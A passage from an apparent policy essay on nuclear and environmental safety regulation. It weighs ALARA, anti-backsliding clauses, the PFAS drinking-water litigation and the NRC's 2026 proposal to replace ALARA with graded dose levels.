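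British law comes closer to what he describes. As Chalmers explains, a regulator there can insist on a measure unless its cost is "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit. If "grossly" meant ten times, a company would have to spend up to $10 million for a benefit worth $1 million. A company that disagrees must challenge the regulator whose licence it needs, and few do. But a test weighted towards safety can still loosen. If new research halved the value of the benefit, the most the company had to spend would fall from $10 million to $5 million.

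One of Devanney's favourite stories suggests that some of the waste would disappear if officials applied a cost test properly. A forklift at a government laboratory in Idaho dripped slightly radioactive water along half a mile of road. Workers dug up the strip and sent it for expensive burial because a rule treated water from a nuclear storage pool as hazardous. A contractor then repaved the road with a local material that turned out to be more radioactive than what they had removed. Anyone who had compared the cost with the dose averted would have left the road alone.

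Defenders of ALARA also point out that South Korea and China have built reactors cheaply while keeping the principle. Devanney answers that the ratchet works slowly, and that in South Korea the president can restrain the regulator. He adds that nobody knows how cheap Korean reactors would be without ALARA. That would be true whatever they cost, so it doesn't show that ALARA makes them more expensive. If political supervision can limit how strictly regulators apply ALARA, a country could keep the principle and change who supervises the regulator.

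### Harm from plants that nobody builds

Devanney uses estimates by Kharecha and Hansen that, for the same amount of electricity, coal shortens lives 387 times as much as nuclear power, and gas 38 times as much. AI Impacts' case study *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) estimates that forgoing nuclear power causes thousands or tens of thousands of deaths a year in some countries. Regulators are seldom responsible for counting these deaths. When Devanney's group put the argument to Indonesian officials, one replied that he didn't care about the problems with coal, because his job was to make nuclear power as safe as possible.

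A regulator who counts the deaths that ALARA prevents has no good reason to ignore the deaths that may result when a utility cancels a reactor. Critics call the latter speculative because nobody can name a victim, and because blaming a rule means assuming that it raised the cost, that the cost stopped the plant and that a dirtier plant ran in its place. The people ALARA saves are no easier to identify, and both figures come from multiplying small risks by large populations.

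The argument doesn't require much certainty either. Suppose a new rule would halve the harm from a nuclear plant, from 2 units a year to 1, but there is a probability *p* that its cost stops the plant and a coal plant runs instead, causing 387 units of harm:

*expected harm with the rule = (1 − p) × 1 + p × 387 = 1 + 386p*

The rule does more harm than good once *p* exceeds 1 in 386, or about 0.26%. If gas replaces the nuclear plant, the threshold is 1 in 37, or about 2.7%. A single $30,000 shield will hardly affect whether a utility builds a plant, but hundreds of requirements together easily could.

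The weak point is the assumption about what replaces the plant. If the alternative is as safe as nuclear power, the rule does no harm of this kind at any value of *p*. Devanney compares nuclear power only with sources that can run at any time, which excludes wind and solar power. He also reports that growth in US electricity demand fell from 7% a year to 2% or less in the 1980s, leaving the country with too many power plants. Some of the cancelled reactors would therefore have had little to replace, unless they were cheap enough to displace existing coal plants. The case is stronger in poor countries that are short of electricity. Devanney cites an estimate that in less developed economies each additional 100 watts of consumption per person adds 22 days to life expectancy.

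The same kind of calculation can also compare total harms when the question is about marginal ones. Devanney recognises that his principle concerns the last dollar spent on safety, but as a rough substitute he proposes that every source of electricity should cause the same loss of life per kilowatt-hour. However, nuclear power might be 38 times safer than gas because its safety measures are cheap and effective, in which case the last dollar could still be well spent. Relaxing the rules until the two sources were equally harmful would then cause more deaths and save very little money.

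### Who decides that costs have changed

Any regulated company can say that its costs have gone up. It knows more about them than the regulator does, and it profits if the regulator believes it. The dose figure in the Welsh case came from the applicant, and Devanney is trying to sell a reactor. But Cohen reports that NRC estimates were usually too low, which suggests that regulators' figures can be biased as well.

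A further problem is that a company's costs depend partly on how well it is run. Devanney repeats a claim that around 1990 the Susquehanna nuclear plant in Pennsylvania spent $100 million on a fifth emergency diesel generator. He says a marine generator of the same size cost about $1.2 million in South Korea in 2000. The generator might be worth having at the second price but would look like a terrible investment at the first, so a company could get weaker rules by wasting money if the regulator relied on what it spent. Devanney would reply that nuclear paperwork explains much of the difference. That may be right, but it would be a reason to relax the paperwork rather than the safety requirement.

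Part of the solution is to use figures that the company doesn't control. Competitive bids can show what equipment should cost. Devanney would also require developers of test reactors to buy accident insurance, and the insurer's inspector could stop the tests by withdrawing cover. An insurer has reason to estimate the danger accurately, because it loses money if its estimate is too low and loses business if it is too high. But insurance works best for accidents with identifiable victims and would be much less useful for small routine doses.

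### New evidence and new costs

Justifying a looser rule requires fewer assumptions when the evidence has changed than when costs have changed. Suppose regulators accept a dose of 10 millisieverts when they believe the risk of fatal cancer is 5% per sievert, which makes the added risk 0.05%. If better research shows that the risk is actually 2.5% per sievert, people could receive 20 millisieverts at the same added risk. Even someone who refuses to trade safety for money could agree to this, because nobody would face more danger than the original rule was meant to allow.

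This kind of loosening needs good evidence, and a regulator willing to give that evidence the same weight as equally good evidence of greater harm. Cohen's findings on emergency cooling support it, as does most of Chalmers's case. Chalmers also mentions that the United States has begun to ease its requirement for heavy restraints on pipes, after decades of experience suggested that pipes leak detectably long before they break.

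When costs rise and the evidence stays the same, loosening a standard exposes people to more risk. To justify it, one must accept that money can be weighed against lives, that the costs are honestly reported, and that it is fair for workers to receive the extra dose while electricity customers get the savings. Paying the workers more might make the arrangement fair, though it would use up some of the savings.

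The price of coal doesn't appear in the NRC's cost test, so a shield that passes when coal is expensive still passes when coal is cheap. Devanney's complaint that cheap coal left nuclear power stranded is therefore a reason to drop the shield only if paying for it would help to close the plant, and if whatever replaced the plant would do people more harm.

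## The case for standards that cannot be weakened

Legislatures have sometimes created one-way standards deliberately, though Devanney and other critics treat them as a failure of regulation. Several US laws contain an *anti-backsliding clause*, which forbids an agency to replace a standard with a weaker one, even if the agency now thinks the standard costs too much. Supporters accept that such a clause will sometimes preserve a bad rule, because they expect that officials free to weaken standards would mostly weaken good ones.

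### Pressure, investment and feasibility

That expectation is based on who has reason to ask for changes. A company that spends millions of dollars a year complying with a rule has good reason to ask for a weaker one every year, while each person the rule protects may gain too little to notice. The company needs to succeed only once. If a rule has a 5% chance of being weakened each year, it has a 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, chance of lasting twenty years unchanged. An anti-backsliding clause stops the company from seeking a weaker rule each year.

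Lee assumes the reverse, that the costs are scattered and the beneficiaries are organised. Both patterns exist, so the argument from pressure is strongest where a few firms bear the costs and a large public benefits. In US radiation protection, opponents of stricter rules have helped to prevent a tighter dose limit for workers, but they have not got the existing limit weakened.

Firms also invest more readily in compliance if they expect a rule to last. Suppose a factory must meet a new limit in five years. It can install filters now for $10 million, or wait and rush the job just before the deadline for $12 million. If the government repeals the rule before then, a factory that waited pays nothing, so installing now is cheaper on average only if the chance of repeal is below one in six. But this argument supports stable rules, and a rule that can only tighten isn't stable. A factory that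 buys filters to meet a limit of 10 units may have to replace them if the limit falls to 4. Devanney wants fixed limits for much the same reason.

Supporters also point out that a standard must be feasible if plants already meet it. Compliance is better evidence of this than a forecast from a company that benefits from a high cost estimate. However, a plant may be able to afford a measure that isn't worth its cost, and equipment like measure B in the earlier example may be worth keeping but not worth buying again. Past compliance is therefore a better reason to hold existing plants to a standard than to impose it on new ones, though US environmental law often sets stricter standards for new plants.

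### Harm that cannot be undone

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher made the argument from irreversible harm precise. They considered whether to develop wild land that nobody could later restore. If people expect to learn more about what the land is worth, the chance to act on that knowledge has its own value, and developing the land now removes that chance. A comparison of average costs and benefits that omits this value will favor development too often.

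The same reasoning applies to a rule against discharging a chemical into groundwater. Suppose that dropping the rule would save industry $3 million in each of two periods. There is an even chance that the chemical is harmful. If it is, discharging it in either period or both will cause $10 million of damage in the second period, and nobody can clean it up. The expected gain from dropping the rule now, in millions of dollars, is:

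*3 + 3 − (0.5 × 10) = 1*

Keeping the rule forever gains nothing, so a regulator who compares only these two options will drop it. But suppose research will settle whether the chemical is harmful before the second period. The regulator can keep the rule for now and drop it later only if the chemical proves harmless:

*(0.5 × 3) + (0.5 × 0) = 1.5*

Waiting is therefore the best choice. The table shows how the answer depends on the assumptions.

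| Assumptions | Drop the rule now | Keep it, then decide |
|---|---|---|
| Damage is permanent; research settles the question | 1 | 1.5 |
| Damage is permanent; research settles nothing | 1 | 0 |
| Restoring the rule would prevent the damage; research settles the question | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| Damage is permanent; research settles the question; the industry closes for good unless the rule goes now | 1 | 0 |

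In the second row, the regulator learns nothing between the first and second periods. Dropping the rule in the second period would lose $2 million on average, so the regulator keeps it and gains nothing. Waiting is the better choice only if research has more than a two-thirds chance of settling the question. Sometimes learning how harmful a chemical is requires allowing some exposure, and a strict rule then prevents the learning that would justify it.

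The last row covers benefits that people lose permanently by waiting. A utility that cancels a reactor may never revive the project, and if a coal plant runs instead, the deaths it causes are as irreversible as deaths from radiation. The argument therefore supports caution only when the harm from loosening a rule is harder to reverse than the harm from keeping it.

It is also a poor argument for a clause that permanently forbids weakening. In the first row, waiting is worth $1.5 million only because the regulator can drop the rule after learning that the chemical is harmless. Under a strict anti-backsliding clause, the regulator could not drop it, and waiting would be worth nothing. Such a clause makes tightening irreversible, so by Arrow and Fisher's reasoning, a regulator who expects to learn more should hesitate before setting a strict standard.

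The case for forbidding any relaxation is much stronger for pollutants that accumulate, such as chemicals in groundwater, than for radiation from routine plant operation. A worker's dose is permanent, but a plant that relaxes its precautions can restore them the next year. Suppose the collective dose at US power reactors rose by half for one year before the NRC reversed a mistaken change. At 2024 levels that would add about 2,450 person-rem, which under the linear model means one or two eventual cancer deaths, an irreversible but limited harm.

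### Anti-backsliding clauses in US law

The Clean Water Act requires factories and sewage works to have permits that limit what they discharge. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) first banned weaker permits in its own regulations. Industry and environmental groups both challenged the ban, but a federal appeals court upheld it, and Congress wrote it into the Act in 1987. The clause at issue in *Rio Hondo Land & Cattle Co. v. EPA* prohibits a new permit from containing limits "less stringent than the comparable effluent limitations in the previous permit".

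This clause is only a weak ratchet because it has broad exceptions, including one for good new evidence. Officials may loosen a limit if the plant has changed substantially, if events beyond its control make this necessary, or if it installed the required equipment, ran it properly and still failed to comply. They may also loosen it because of new information that would have justified a looser limit originally, though a revised regulation doesn't count. According to EPA guidance, even a loosened limit must comply with national guidelines and state water-quality standards. In *Rio Hondo*, the court let EPA raise a limit on nitrogen because the agency had relied on a new state study and properly applied an exception.

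The anti-backsliding clause can still make permit holders resist strict limits. *Antibacksliding*, a law article on the clause, compares a permit to a contract and advises dischargers to examine its terms carefully before agreeing. A factory owner might accept an ambitious limit as an experiment if the factory could return to the old one, but will fight for a lenient limit at the start if it can't.

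The Safe Drinking Water Act has a stricter clause. EPA must review each national drinking-water standard at least every six years, and each revision "shall maintain, or provide for greater, protection of the health of persons". When EPA first sets a limit, it may choose a less strict one if the benefits would not justify the costs, but the clause has no matching exception that would let EPA weaken a limit later because it costs too much. The Act does allow some flexibility on timing, since a limit normally takes effect after three years and EPA or a state may allow up to two more for construction.

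The clause protects people's health rather than a particular number, so new evidence could in principle justify a higher limit. EPA's *Rescission of Regulatory Determinations and Removal of Related Provisions for Four PFAS* (2026), a proposed rule, cites a 2003 ruling that makes this difficult. In that case, on radioactive substances in water, the court accepted EPA's view that a revision must keep the protection the existing limit actually provides. Suppose a limit was meant to hold the added risk of cancer to 1 in 100,000, and research then shows the chemical to be a tenth as dangerous as EPA thought. A limit ten times higher would carry the risk EPA originally accepted. But that risk is ten times what people actually face under the existing limit, so the clause would appear to forbid the change. EPA could loosen the limit only if research found a threshold below which the chemical did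 no harm, and a linear model assumes there is no such threshold.

A court has applied a similar restriction at an earlier stage. In 2011 EPA decided to regulate perchlorate, a chemical used in rocket fuel. It withdrew that decision in 2020 after new scientific analysis, before it had set a limit. In 2023 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court that hears challenges to drinking-water rules, held that EPA had no power to withdraw the decision. The ruling comes very close to a full ratchet, since new evidence could not reverse the decision.

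The third clause, in the federal efficiency statute for household appliances, bars the Energy Department from issuing "any amended standard which increases the maximum allowable energy use" of a product. In January 2001, the outgoing Clinton administration published a standard requiring new central air conditioners to be about 30% more efficient. The Bush administration replaced it with one that required about 20%. In 2004, a federal appeals court ruled that the clause had protected the stricter standard from the day it was published, years before manufacturers had to meet it.

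There are ways around this ban, too. The department can grant hardship relief to individual manufacturers, or create a separate class, with a looser standard, for products that have a useful feature others lack. In 2020 it created such a class for dishwashers that finish a normal cycle within an hour, and at first set no energy limit for them.

### The dispute over PFAS limits

PFAS are a family of thousands of synthetic chemicals that hardly break down in nature. In April 2024 EPA set the first national limits on six of them in drinking water. *EPA Rollback Plan for PFAS Drinking Water Standards* (Jones, 2026) lists limits of 4 parts per trillion each for PFOA and PFOS, and 10 parts per trillion each for PFHxS, PFNA and GenX. The rule also restricts mixtures of the last three with one another or with the sixth chemical, PFBS. EPA projected that the whole rule would prevent 9,614 deaths over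 the following decades, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *EPA’s Proposal to Remove Drinking Water Standards for Four PFAS*.

Two associations of water utilities challenged the rule in the D.C. Circuit. In May 2025, after the change of administration, EPA announced that it would keep the limits on PFOA and PFOS but withdraw the rest. In September it asked the court to strike down the limits it was withdrawing, according to the timeline in the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *PFAS in Drinking Water*. EPA argued that it had not followed the required procedure when it set them. The Act requires the agency to invite comments on whether to regulate a chemical and make a final decision by the time it proposes a limit, but in 2023 EPA proposed the limits along with a preliminary decision.

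Community groups defending the rule replied that a procedural error could not justify cancelling the limits. According to Bloomberg Law's *EPA’s Effort to Pull Back PFAS Limits Spurs Statutory Tug of War*, they called the request "an end run" around restrictions that Congress had imposed on purpose. In January 2026 three judges unanimously refused the request, finding the merits "not so clear as to warrant summary action", as quoted in Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Rejects EPA's Bid To Partially Vacate PFAS Drinking Water Rule*. In June 2026 the same court also declined the administration's request to revoke a 2024 limit on soot, as King (2026) reported in *DC Circuit rebuffs Trump bid to revoke Biden soot rule*.

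EPA next asked the court to suspend the part of the case about the limits it meant to repeal. The utilities opposed this, although they wanted the limits gone. In a March filing, AMWA (2026), one of the two associations, argued that the anti-backsliding clause made it "all but inevitable" that the court would have to rule on the 2024 limits anyway. The court refused the suspension, and in May EPA itself proposed to repeal the limits.

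The proposal gives two reasons why the clause doesn't apply. EPA first argues that the clause covers only revisions of lawful standards. Nobody calls it backsliding when a court strikes down an unlawful limit, so EPA thinks it may correct its own unlawful act too. But an agency would then be judging its predecessor's work. Almost any long rulemaking contains a step that a later administration could call unlawful, so the clause might protect only the rules that the administration in power wanted to keep.

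EPA's second argument is that repeal would leave people's protection unchanged, because utilities don't have to meet the limits until April 2029. The court's emphasis on the protection a limit actually provides lends this some support. But accepting the argument would leave every new standard open to repeal until its deadline. For a rule issued in April 2024, that period includes the whole of the next presidential term. It would also penalise utilities that installed filters early, which is the problem stable rules are supposed to solve. The 2004 appliance ruling went against EPA's position, though that statute is worded differently.

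The two arguments also use different baselines. EPA compares repeal with having no limits at all when it argues that protection would not fall, but with the 2024 rule in full effect when it estimates the savings. Compared with the 2024 rule, removing the PFHxS limit would save $11.6 million a year and lose $6.7 million in benefits. The benefit figure is incomplete because it counts the additional PFOA and PFOS that filters for PFHxS would remove but not the harm from PFHxS itself. EPA could not make a comparably reliable estimate for the other chemicals.

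An agency that wanted to loosen the PFHxS limit on its merits might start from those figures. But EPA has said its proposal doesn't rest on any new assessment of costs or health risks, and it isn't inviting comments on them. It argues that the perchlorate ruling is different because new evidence prompted that withdrawal, while a legal error prompted this one. If the court agrees, EPA will be able to undo a decision because it took two steps in the wrong order, but not because the chemical turns out to be less dangerous than it thought. That is a strange result for a safety law, and it gives agencies a reason to argue about procedure when their real disagreement is about costs or science.

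The D.C. Circuit heard the case on 18 September 2026. According to the National Law Review's *D.C. Court Hears Arguments on PFAS Drinking Water Limits*, the judges repeatedly asked how EPA's shortcut had harmed the utilities, which had still been able to comment. They also asked whether EPA can reverse a decision to regulate. The article describes the PFOA and PFOS limits as likely to survive and the others as less certain. If the court struck down the other limits but left the decisions to regulate in place, EPA would have to propose new limits, because the Act requires a proposal within 24 months of such a decision. No ruling had been reported by late November 2026. Jones found that EPA had not completed the repeal by 21 November, so the 2024 rule remained in force.

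EPA has proposed giving utilities more time to comply with its limits on PFOA and PFOS, until April 2031 for those that apply and qualify. Mondaq reports that one of EPA's reasons is that the technology may become cheaper. Monitoring found average levels above 4 parts per trillion in at least one sample at 1,147 of 10,129 water systems, which together serve about 54.7 million people. A delay leaves the limit just as strict, but customers of a utility that waits until 2031 may drink water above it for two more years.

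### The principle of non-regression

International lawyers have developed a broader principle, *non-regression*, under which governments should not reduce the environmental protection they have achieved. It draws on human-rights law, where a United Nations committee has held since 1990 that a state must fully justify any deliberate step backwards on rights such as health and housing. The French jurist Michel Prieur argued for a similar principle for the environment, and France added one to its Environment Code in 2016. The Escazú Agreement, a 2018 treaty among Latin American and Caribbean countries, lists non-regression among its guiding principles. Under the Paris Agreement, each country's new climate pledge should go further than its last.

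These commitments are looser than the clause in the Safe Drinking Water Act. The French version takes account of current scientific and technical knowledge, which leaves room for new evidence. It also binds ministers but not parliament, which in 2020 let sugar-beet growers temporarily use a banned group of pesticides again. The 2020 trade agreement between Britain and the European Union forbids either side to weaken its environmental protection, but only if doing so affects trade or investment. This ban is meant to stop one side from attracting business by lowering its standards. No general rule of international law yet requires every state to follow the principle.

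### A duty to give reasons

Courts can also protect a standard from hasty repeal without making it permanent. In 1977 the US Department of Transportation ordered carmakers to equip all new cars with airbags or automatic seat belts by the 1984 model year. The Reagan administration cancelled the order in 1981. The department's safety agency had concluded that the rule might save few lives, because manufacturers planned to put automatic belts in nearly all their cars and drivers would be able to detach them. State Farm, a car insurer, sued.

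The Supreme Court ruled against the agency in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), holding that an agency must give a reasoned explanation for removing a safety rule, just as it must for adopting one. All nine justices agreed that the agency should have considered requiring airbags alone. Five also thought it had dismissed automatic belts too quickly. Drivers have to remember to fasten an ordinary belt, but an automatic belt works unless someone detaches it.

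An agency with good reasons can meet this duty whether it tightens or loosens a rule, so the duty is not a ratchet. The four justices who disagreed about the belts wrote that a change of president is a reasonable basis for reassessing a rule's costs and benefits. In 2009 the Court added that an agency need not prove its new policy better than the old one. But it must explain itself more fully if it contradicts its earlier factual findings or if people have relied on the old policy. A company that has already paid for filters therefore gets some protection, but a bad rule can still be repealed.

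The duty favors whatever rule already exists, since an agency that leaves a rule alone seldom has to explain why. But that makes both tightening and loosening harder. If the NRC removes ALARA, it will have to meet the same test and explain why it defended ALARA as reasonable in 2021.

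## The case for a defined stopping point

Supporters of the middle position accept the duty to reduce doses below the limit but hold that the rules should state where that duty ends. They agree with Devanney that ALARA has had no end in practice, and with his opponents that a plant should prevent harm when it can do so cheaply.

A stopping point can be strict. At $5,200 per person-rem, the operator in the earlier example has to install A and B but can refuse C. A stricter country could set the figure at $25,000 and require C as well, and the operator would still know when it had met the requirement. Regulators could tighten the requirement later, but they would have to change a published number and defend the change.

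### Four ways to end the duty

A price per unit of risk lets a plant refuse a measure by showing that it costs too much for the dose it averts. This counters the expectation that plants will install whatever is available, and it can also make managers less afraid of inspectors. For the manager considering a $30,000 shield, buying it was cheaper than facing a 10% chance of a $400,000 dispute, which would cost $40,000 on average. If inspectors had to accept the official price and that chance fell to 1%, the average cost of leaving the shield out would fall to $4,000.

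But the NRC has had an official price per person-rem since 1975, and the industry's spending benchmarks still exceed it. A price ends the duty to keep reducing doses only if inspectors must accept it too. It can also go out of date, and it can't replace limits on individual doses because it doesn't reflect how the dose is distributed. A $30,000 measure that spares one worker 5 rem fails the test at $6,000 per person-rem, while one that spares 10,000 people a thousandth of a rem each passes at $3,000.

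Graded dose levels specify which precautions apply at each dose. With the existing 0.5 rem threshold for monitoring workers, for example, nobody has to argue about whether monitoring is reasonable. Such levels remove much of the uncertainty about what an inspector will want. They also prevent a record low dose in one year from becoming the requirement for the next.

The drawback is that plants can ignore cheap improvements below the lowest level. Suppose a regulator requires no analysis of public doses below 25 millirem a year, and 10,000 people near a plant each receive 20. Eliminating their collective dose of 200 person-rem a year would be worth about $1 million annually at the NRC's dollar value for a person-rem, but the plant need not look for a way to do so. Levels also stay the same despite new evidence until somebody revises them, and they can become a ratchet if officials keep adding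 precautions to each one.

A backfit test limits the changes a regulator can require. The NRC's version normally allows a change only if it brings a substantial gain in safety that justifies the cost. The test doesn't apply when a plant is breaking an existing rule, or when the change is necessary for *adequate protection*, the minimum level of safety that the law requires regardless of cost. The Union of Concerned Scientists challenged an early version, and in 1987 the D.C. Circuit struck it down because it could have let cost influence that minimum. The NRC rewrote the rule, and the court upheld it in 1989.

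The test makes officials count costs that they would otherwise leave to electricity customers. However, it mainly protects plants that already have a licence, so requirements for new designs can keep growing. It also applies only when the NRC adds a requirement, not when it removes one.

A rule with an expiry date lapses unless officials renew it, so it can't survive just because nobody has reviewed it. In April 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC and other agencies that regulate energy to attach expiry dates to many of their rules, with renewals of up to five years at a time. The NRC issued its Sunset Rule in 2026. One of its provisions covered a 2009 requirement that designers of new reactors assess what would happen if a large airliner hit the plant. The NRC withdrew that provision after receiving adverse comments.

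A review every five years is least informative for a rule like that one. Airliners so rarely hit buildings that five years without a crash reveal almost nothing about the risk. An agency with hundreds of rules may also let a good one lapse because it has no staff free to defend it, or renew them all without much thought. And a plant's operator will hesitate to install equipment that lasts 15 years if the rule requiring it might expire in five.

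A price and a set of dose levels can offset some of each other's faults, because a plant can use the levels to determine when it has to look for improvements and the price to decide which ones to make.

### Britain's stopping point

Britain's general workplace regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, treats a yearly risk of death below one in a million as broadly acceptable and doesn't usually ask for further action below that level. At 5% per sievert, that risk corresponds to a dose of 0.02 millisieverts, or 2 millirem. But even below that level, employers still have a legal duty to do whatever is reasonably practicable. In the Welsh case that Chalmers described, the nuclear regulator required changes that, according to the applicant, would reduce doses by only 0.0001 millisieverts a year.

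A government taskforce led by the economist John Fingleton reported on British nuclear regulation in November 2025. It criticised regulators and companies for excessive caution, and called for safety decisions to be more proportionate to the risk. The government accepted its recommendations in principle within days.

The law may limit how much new guidance can achieve. The requirement to adopt a measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate comes from a 1949 court judgment. A regulator can tell its inspectors to stop asking for small reductions, but a court could still hold that an employer should have made them. An employer worried about lawsuits may therefore keep making reductions past the regulator's stopping point.

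### From the presidential order to the NRC's proposal

The United States went further on 23 May 2025, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14300. The order directed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to revise all its regulations within 18 months and set a goal of quadrupling nuclear capacity to 400 gigawatts by 2050. According to the NRC, the order requires it to reconsider both the linear no-threshold model and ALARA, and to "specifically consider adopting determinate radiation limits". A plant with doses below such limits would have no duty to reduce them further.

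The Energy Department dropped ALARA first, in January 2026. The department oversees the national laboratories and nuclear weapons sites, so the change didn't affect the plants the NRC licenses. McDermott (2026) noted the decision in *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule*, an Associated Press story about the NRC's own plan.

The NRC published its proposal on 15 July 2026. It declined to adopt determinate limits for cancer because it found no scientific consensus on a safe dose, and it kept the linear model. It still proposed to replace ALARA with a "graded approach to dose management". Plants would have to take stronger precautions as doses passed each set level, so that nobody exceeded the legal limit. The table lists the main changes.

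| Subject | Current rule | Proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Duty below the limits | Every reasonable effort to keep doses low | Precautions that increase at set dose levels |
| Worker limit | 5 rem a year | 5 rem a year, or up to 10 in a planned year if the five-year total stays within 25 |
| Public limit | 100 millirem a year, with approved exceptions up to 500 | 100 millirem a year, with approved exceptions and no stated maximum |
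| Hourly limit in areas open to the public | 2 millirem | None |
| Target for releases into the air | 10 millirem a year | 25 millirem a year |
| Caregivers of hospital patients who can't yet go home | 500 millirem, or more with an exemption | 2 rem without an exemption |
| Dose allowed in the analysis of some reactor accidents | 2.5 or 6.3 rem | 10 rem |

Much of the graded approach already exists. The NRC gives two examples of precautions below the worker limit, training and monitoring. Kriha, Hill and Craddock (2026), of the law firm Holland & Knight, point out in *NRC Proposes Overhaul of Radiation Protection Framework* that both are already required.

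The stopping point is new, and the NRC plans to put it in guidance. A plant could refuse a measure that costs more than $5,200 per person-rem if doses stayed within the limits. It would need no cost-benefit analysis for public doses below 25 millirem a year. Assuming a risk of 5% per sievert, a dose of 25 millirem carries a risk of about 12 in a million, roughly twelve times the level British regulators call broadly acceptable.

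### Worker doses over several years

Workers could exceed the annual limit under what the NRC calls a planned occupational dose limit extension:

*maximum dose this year = the smaller of 10 rem and (25 rem − total dose in the previous four years)*

A worker who received 4 rem in each of the previous four years could receive up to 9 rem this year. One who received only 0.2 rem in each of those years could receive 10 rem this year, 10 the next and 4.6 the year after. Those 24.6 rem would add about 1.2 percentage points to the worker's risk of fatal cancer, at the international coefficient. The ICRP's recommended limit would allow the same worker no more than 10 rem in five years, and no more than 5 in any one year.

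The NRC argues that annual limits are portions of an acceptable lifetime total, so a worker with low past doses has faced less risk than the limits allow. Plants sometimes keep individuals below the limit by dividing a job among more people. Under the linear model, this doesn't reduce the expected number of cancers. It may also raise the collective dose above what one experienced worker would receive, if each replacement needs time to reach the work and learn what to do.

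However, the worker limit was defensible partly because few people came near it. If a plant treats the unused part of the limit as an allowance to use later, the worker loses the benefit of those low doses. The proposal does offer some protection by requiring the plant to approve the extension in writing beforehand and tell the worker about the risks, and by excluding minors and women who have declared a pregnancy.

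Current rules already let workers receive twice the annual limit in exceptional circumstances, but plants must first establish each worker's lifetime dose. The NRC has no reports of anyone using this procedure since it began in 1991. It thinks the paperwork discourages plants from using it, although the record also suggests that few plants have needed to.

### Higher public limits on request

The public limit would stay at 100 millirem a year, but any applicant could ask for a higher one. The applicant would have to explain why it needed the higher limit and for how long, how it would control doses, and why people would still be safe. The NRC expects to approve mostly exceptions that are short or affect few people. Applicants could also request a higher limit for visitors who spend little time inside a plant's boundary, such as delivery drivers.

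Some flexibility is sensible, since a limit based on a lifetime of exposure may be too strict for someone who visits twice a year. But the proposal removes the current 500 millirem ceiling on exceptions without setting a new one. That makes the limit less predictable than the one it replaces, and the NRC's main complaint about ALARA was that it left too much to judgment. A company could argue for a weaker limit case by case, much as inspectors could once argue for more shielding.

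Similarly, the NRC would drop the hourly limit of 2 millirem outside restricted areas, arguing that the annual limit already protects people. An inspector can check the hourly limit with a meter, but checking the annual limit usually means estimating how long someone will stand in a particular place.

### Whether any duty remains below the limits

A stopping point assumes that there is a duty to reduce doses until that point is reached. Suppose a plant's workers all receive less than 1 rem a year, and the plant has not installed measure A. At $1,000 per person-rem, A easily passes the cost test, so anyone who holds the middle position would require it. But the NRC defines the graded approach as a way to keep doses within the limits, and this plant is already far below them. The proposed guidance explains when a plant may refuse a measure much more fully than when it must accept one.

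The NRC says it wants to restore the original meaning of ALARA, which required dose reductions only when they were reasonable. It also says reductions below the limit should support compliance with the limit. These aims conflict for a measure like A, which is reasonable because it prevents harm cheaply but isn't needed to keep anyone under 5 rem. If the final guidance required plants to adopt measures that pass the cost test, the rule would be a good example of the middle position. If it didn't, the NRC would have replaced the duty with a system for enforcing the limits.

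### The critics

In a statement titled *NRC Proposes to Weaken Radiation Protections, Putting Workers and Communities at Risk*, the Union of Concerned Scientists (2026) accused the NRC of giving in to political pressure. It mainly argued that the agency had reaffirmed a model in which no dose of radiation is safe, then dropped the principle based on that model. Companies could save money on shielding, and workers and neighbours would bear the added risk. Edwin Lyman, the group's director of nuclear power safety, said the proposal would let companies expose people to more radiation "just to save the nuclear industry money".

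The NRC can keep the linear model and drop ALARA without contradicting itself, because the model doesn't determine how much a plant should spend to avoid a small risk. But under that model, higher doses will cause some additional cancers, and the NRC has not estimated how many.

The Environmental Protection Network (2026), a group of more than 800 former EPA staff and appointees, found in *EPN Comments on Reforming and Modernizing the NRC's Radiation Protection Framework* that the NRC's draft economic analysis listed increased exposure of workers and the public under "Benefits". The heading may be a formatting mistake, but the draft also gave no estimate of the health effects, describing them only as unknown in magnitude but probably minimal.

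The NRC's own price for radiation dose could supply one. The NRC values averting a person-rem at $5,200, so each added person-rem should count as a $5,200 cost. An increase of about 1,800 person-rem a year, a little over a third of the total dose to workers at US power reactors in 2024, would cancel the $9.5 million that the NRC expects the industry to save. Adjusting the price for inflation would lower that threshold. Doses might well rise by less, but the NRC should have made the comparison.

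The Environmental Protection Network also doubts that the change would help anyone build reactors. Most construction takes place before any nuclear fuel arrives, and designs that are safer than today's should meet the existing rules more easily. The group asked the NRC to name projects that ALARA had delayed. McDermott quotes the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, who expects no major changes at existing large reactors but thinks clearer requirements would let companies design and build small ones faster. Designers have to decide on shielding and layout years before a plant opens, so uncertainty can cost them money even before any radioactive material arrives. Examples of redesigned or delayed American projects would make that argument much stronger.

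In their joint *Comments of the Attorneys General* (2026), the attorneys general of eleven states, including Illinois, California and Massachusetts, asked the NRC to withdraw the proposal. They called the graded approach "nebulous" and objected to the 45-day comment period. The NRC had allowed 120 days for a major reactor rule in 2024, which drew 173 comments. The radiation proposal drew more than 1,750 by the deadline, and the NRC refused about a dozen requests for more time.

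The most specific legal objection from the State Attorneys General concerns releases into the air. The Clean Air Act lets EPA leave regulation of these releases to the NRC if it finds that the NRC's rules provide "an ample margin of safety". EPA made that finding in 1996 on the understanding that doses from future releases would stay within 10 millirem a year. They argue that EPA would have to issue a rule making a new finding before the NRC could raise the target to 25. The NRC acknowledges that the decision belongs to EPA, but argues that its proposal could still support the same finding.

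The NRC calculates that exposure to 10 millirem every year for 70 years adds a fatal cancer risk of about 35 in 100,000, and that 25 millirem a year adds about 87 in 100,000. It considers both risks small compared with the 20% of Americans who die of cancer, but that comparison would make almost any increase look acceptable. A better defence of the 25 millirem target is that actual releases are much lower. EPA studies covering 412 facilities found none that exceeded 10 millirem and few that exceeded 1. If that is still true, the higher target would put few people at risk, but it would also save the industry very little.

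The states also worry about their own authority. Many states license hospitals, laboratories and other users of radioactive material under agreements with the NRC. These states currently have to meet the essential objectives of the ALARA provision. The NRC proposes to make them adopt its replacement in essentially identical terms, which would apparently stop a state from keeping ALARA as a stricter standard.

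### Modernising ALARA, or going further

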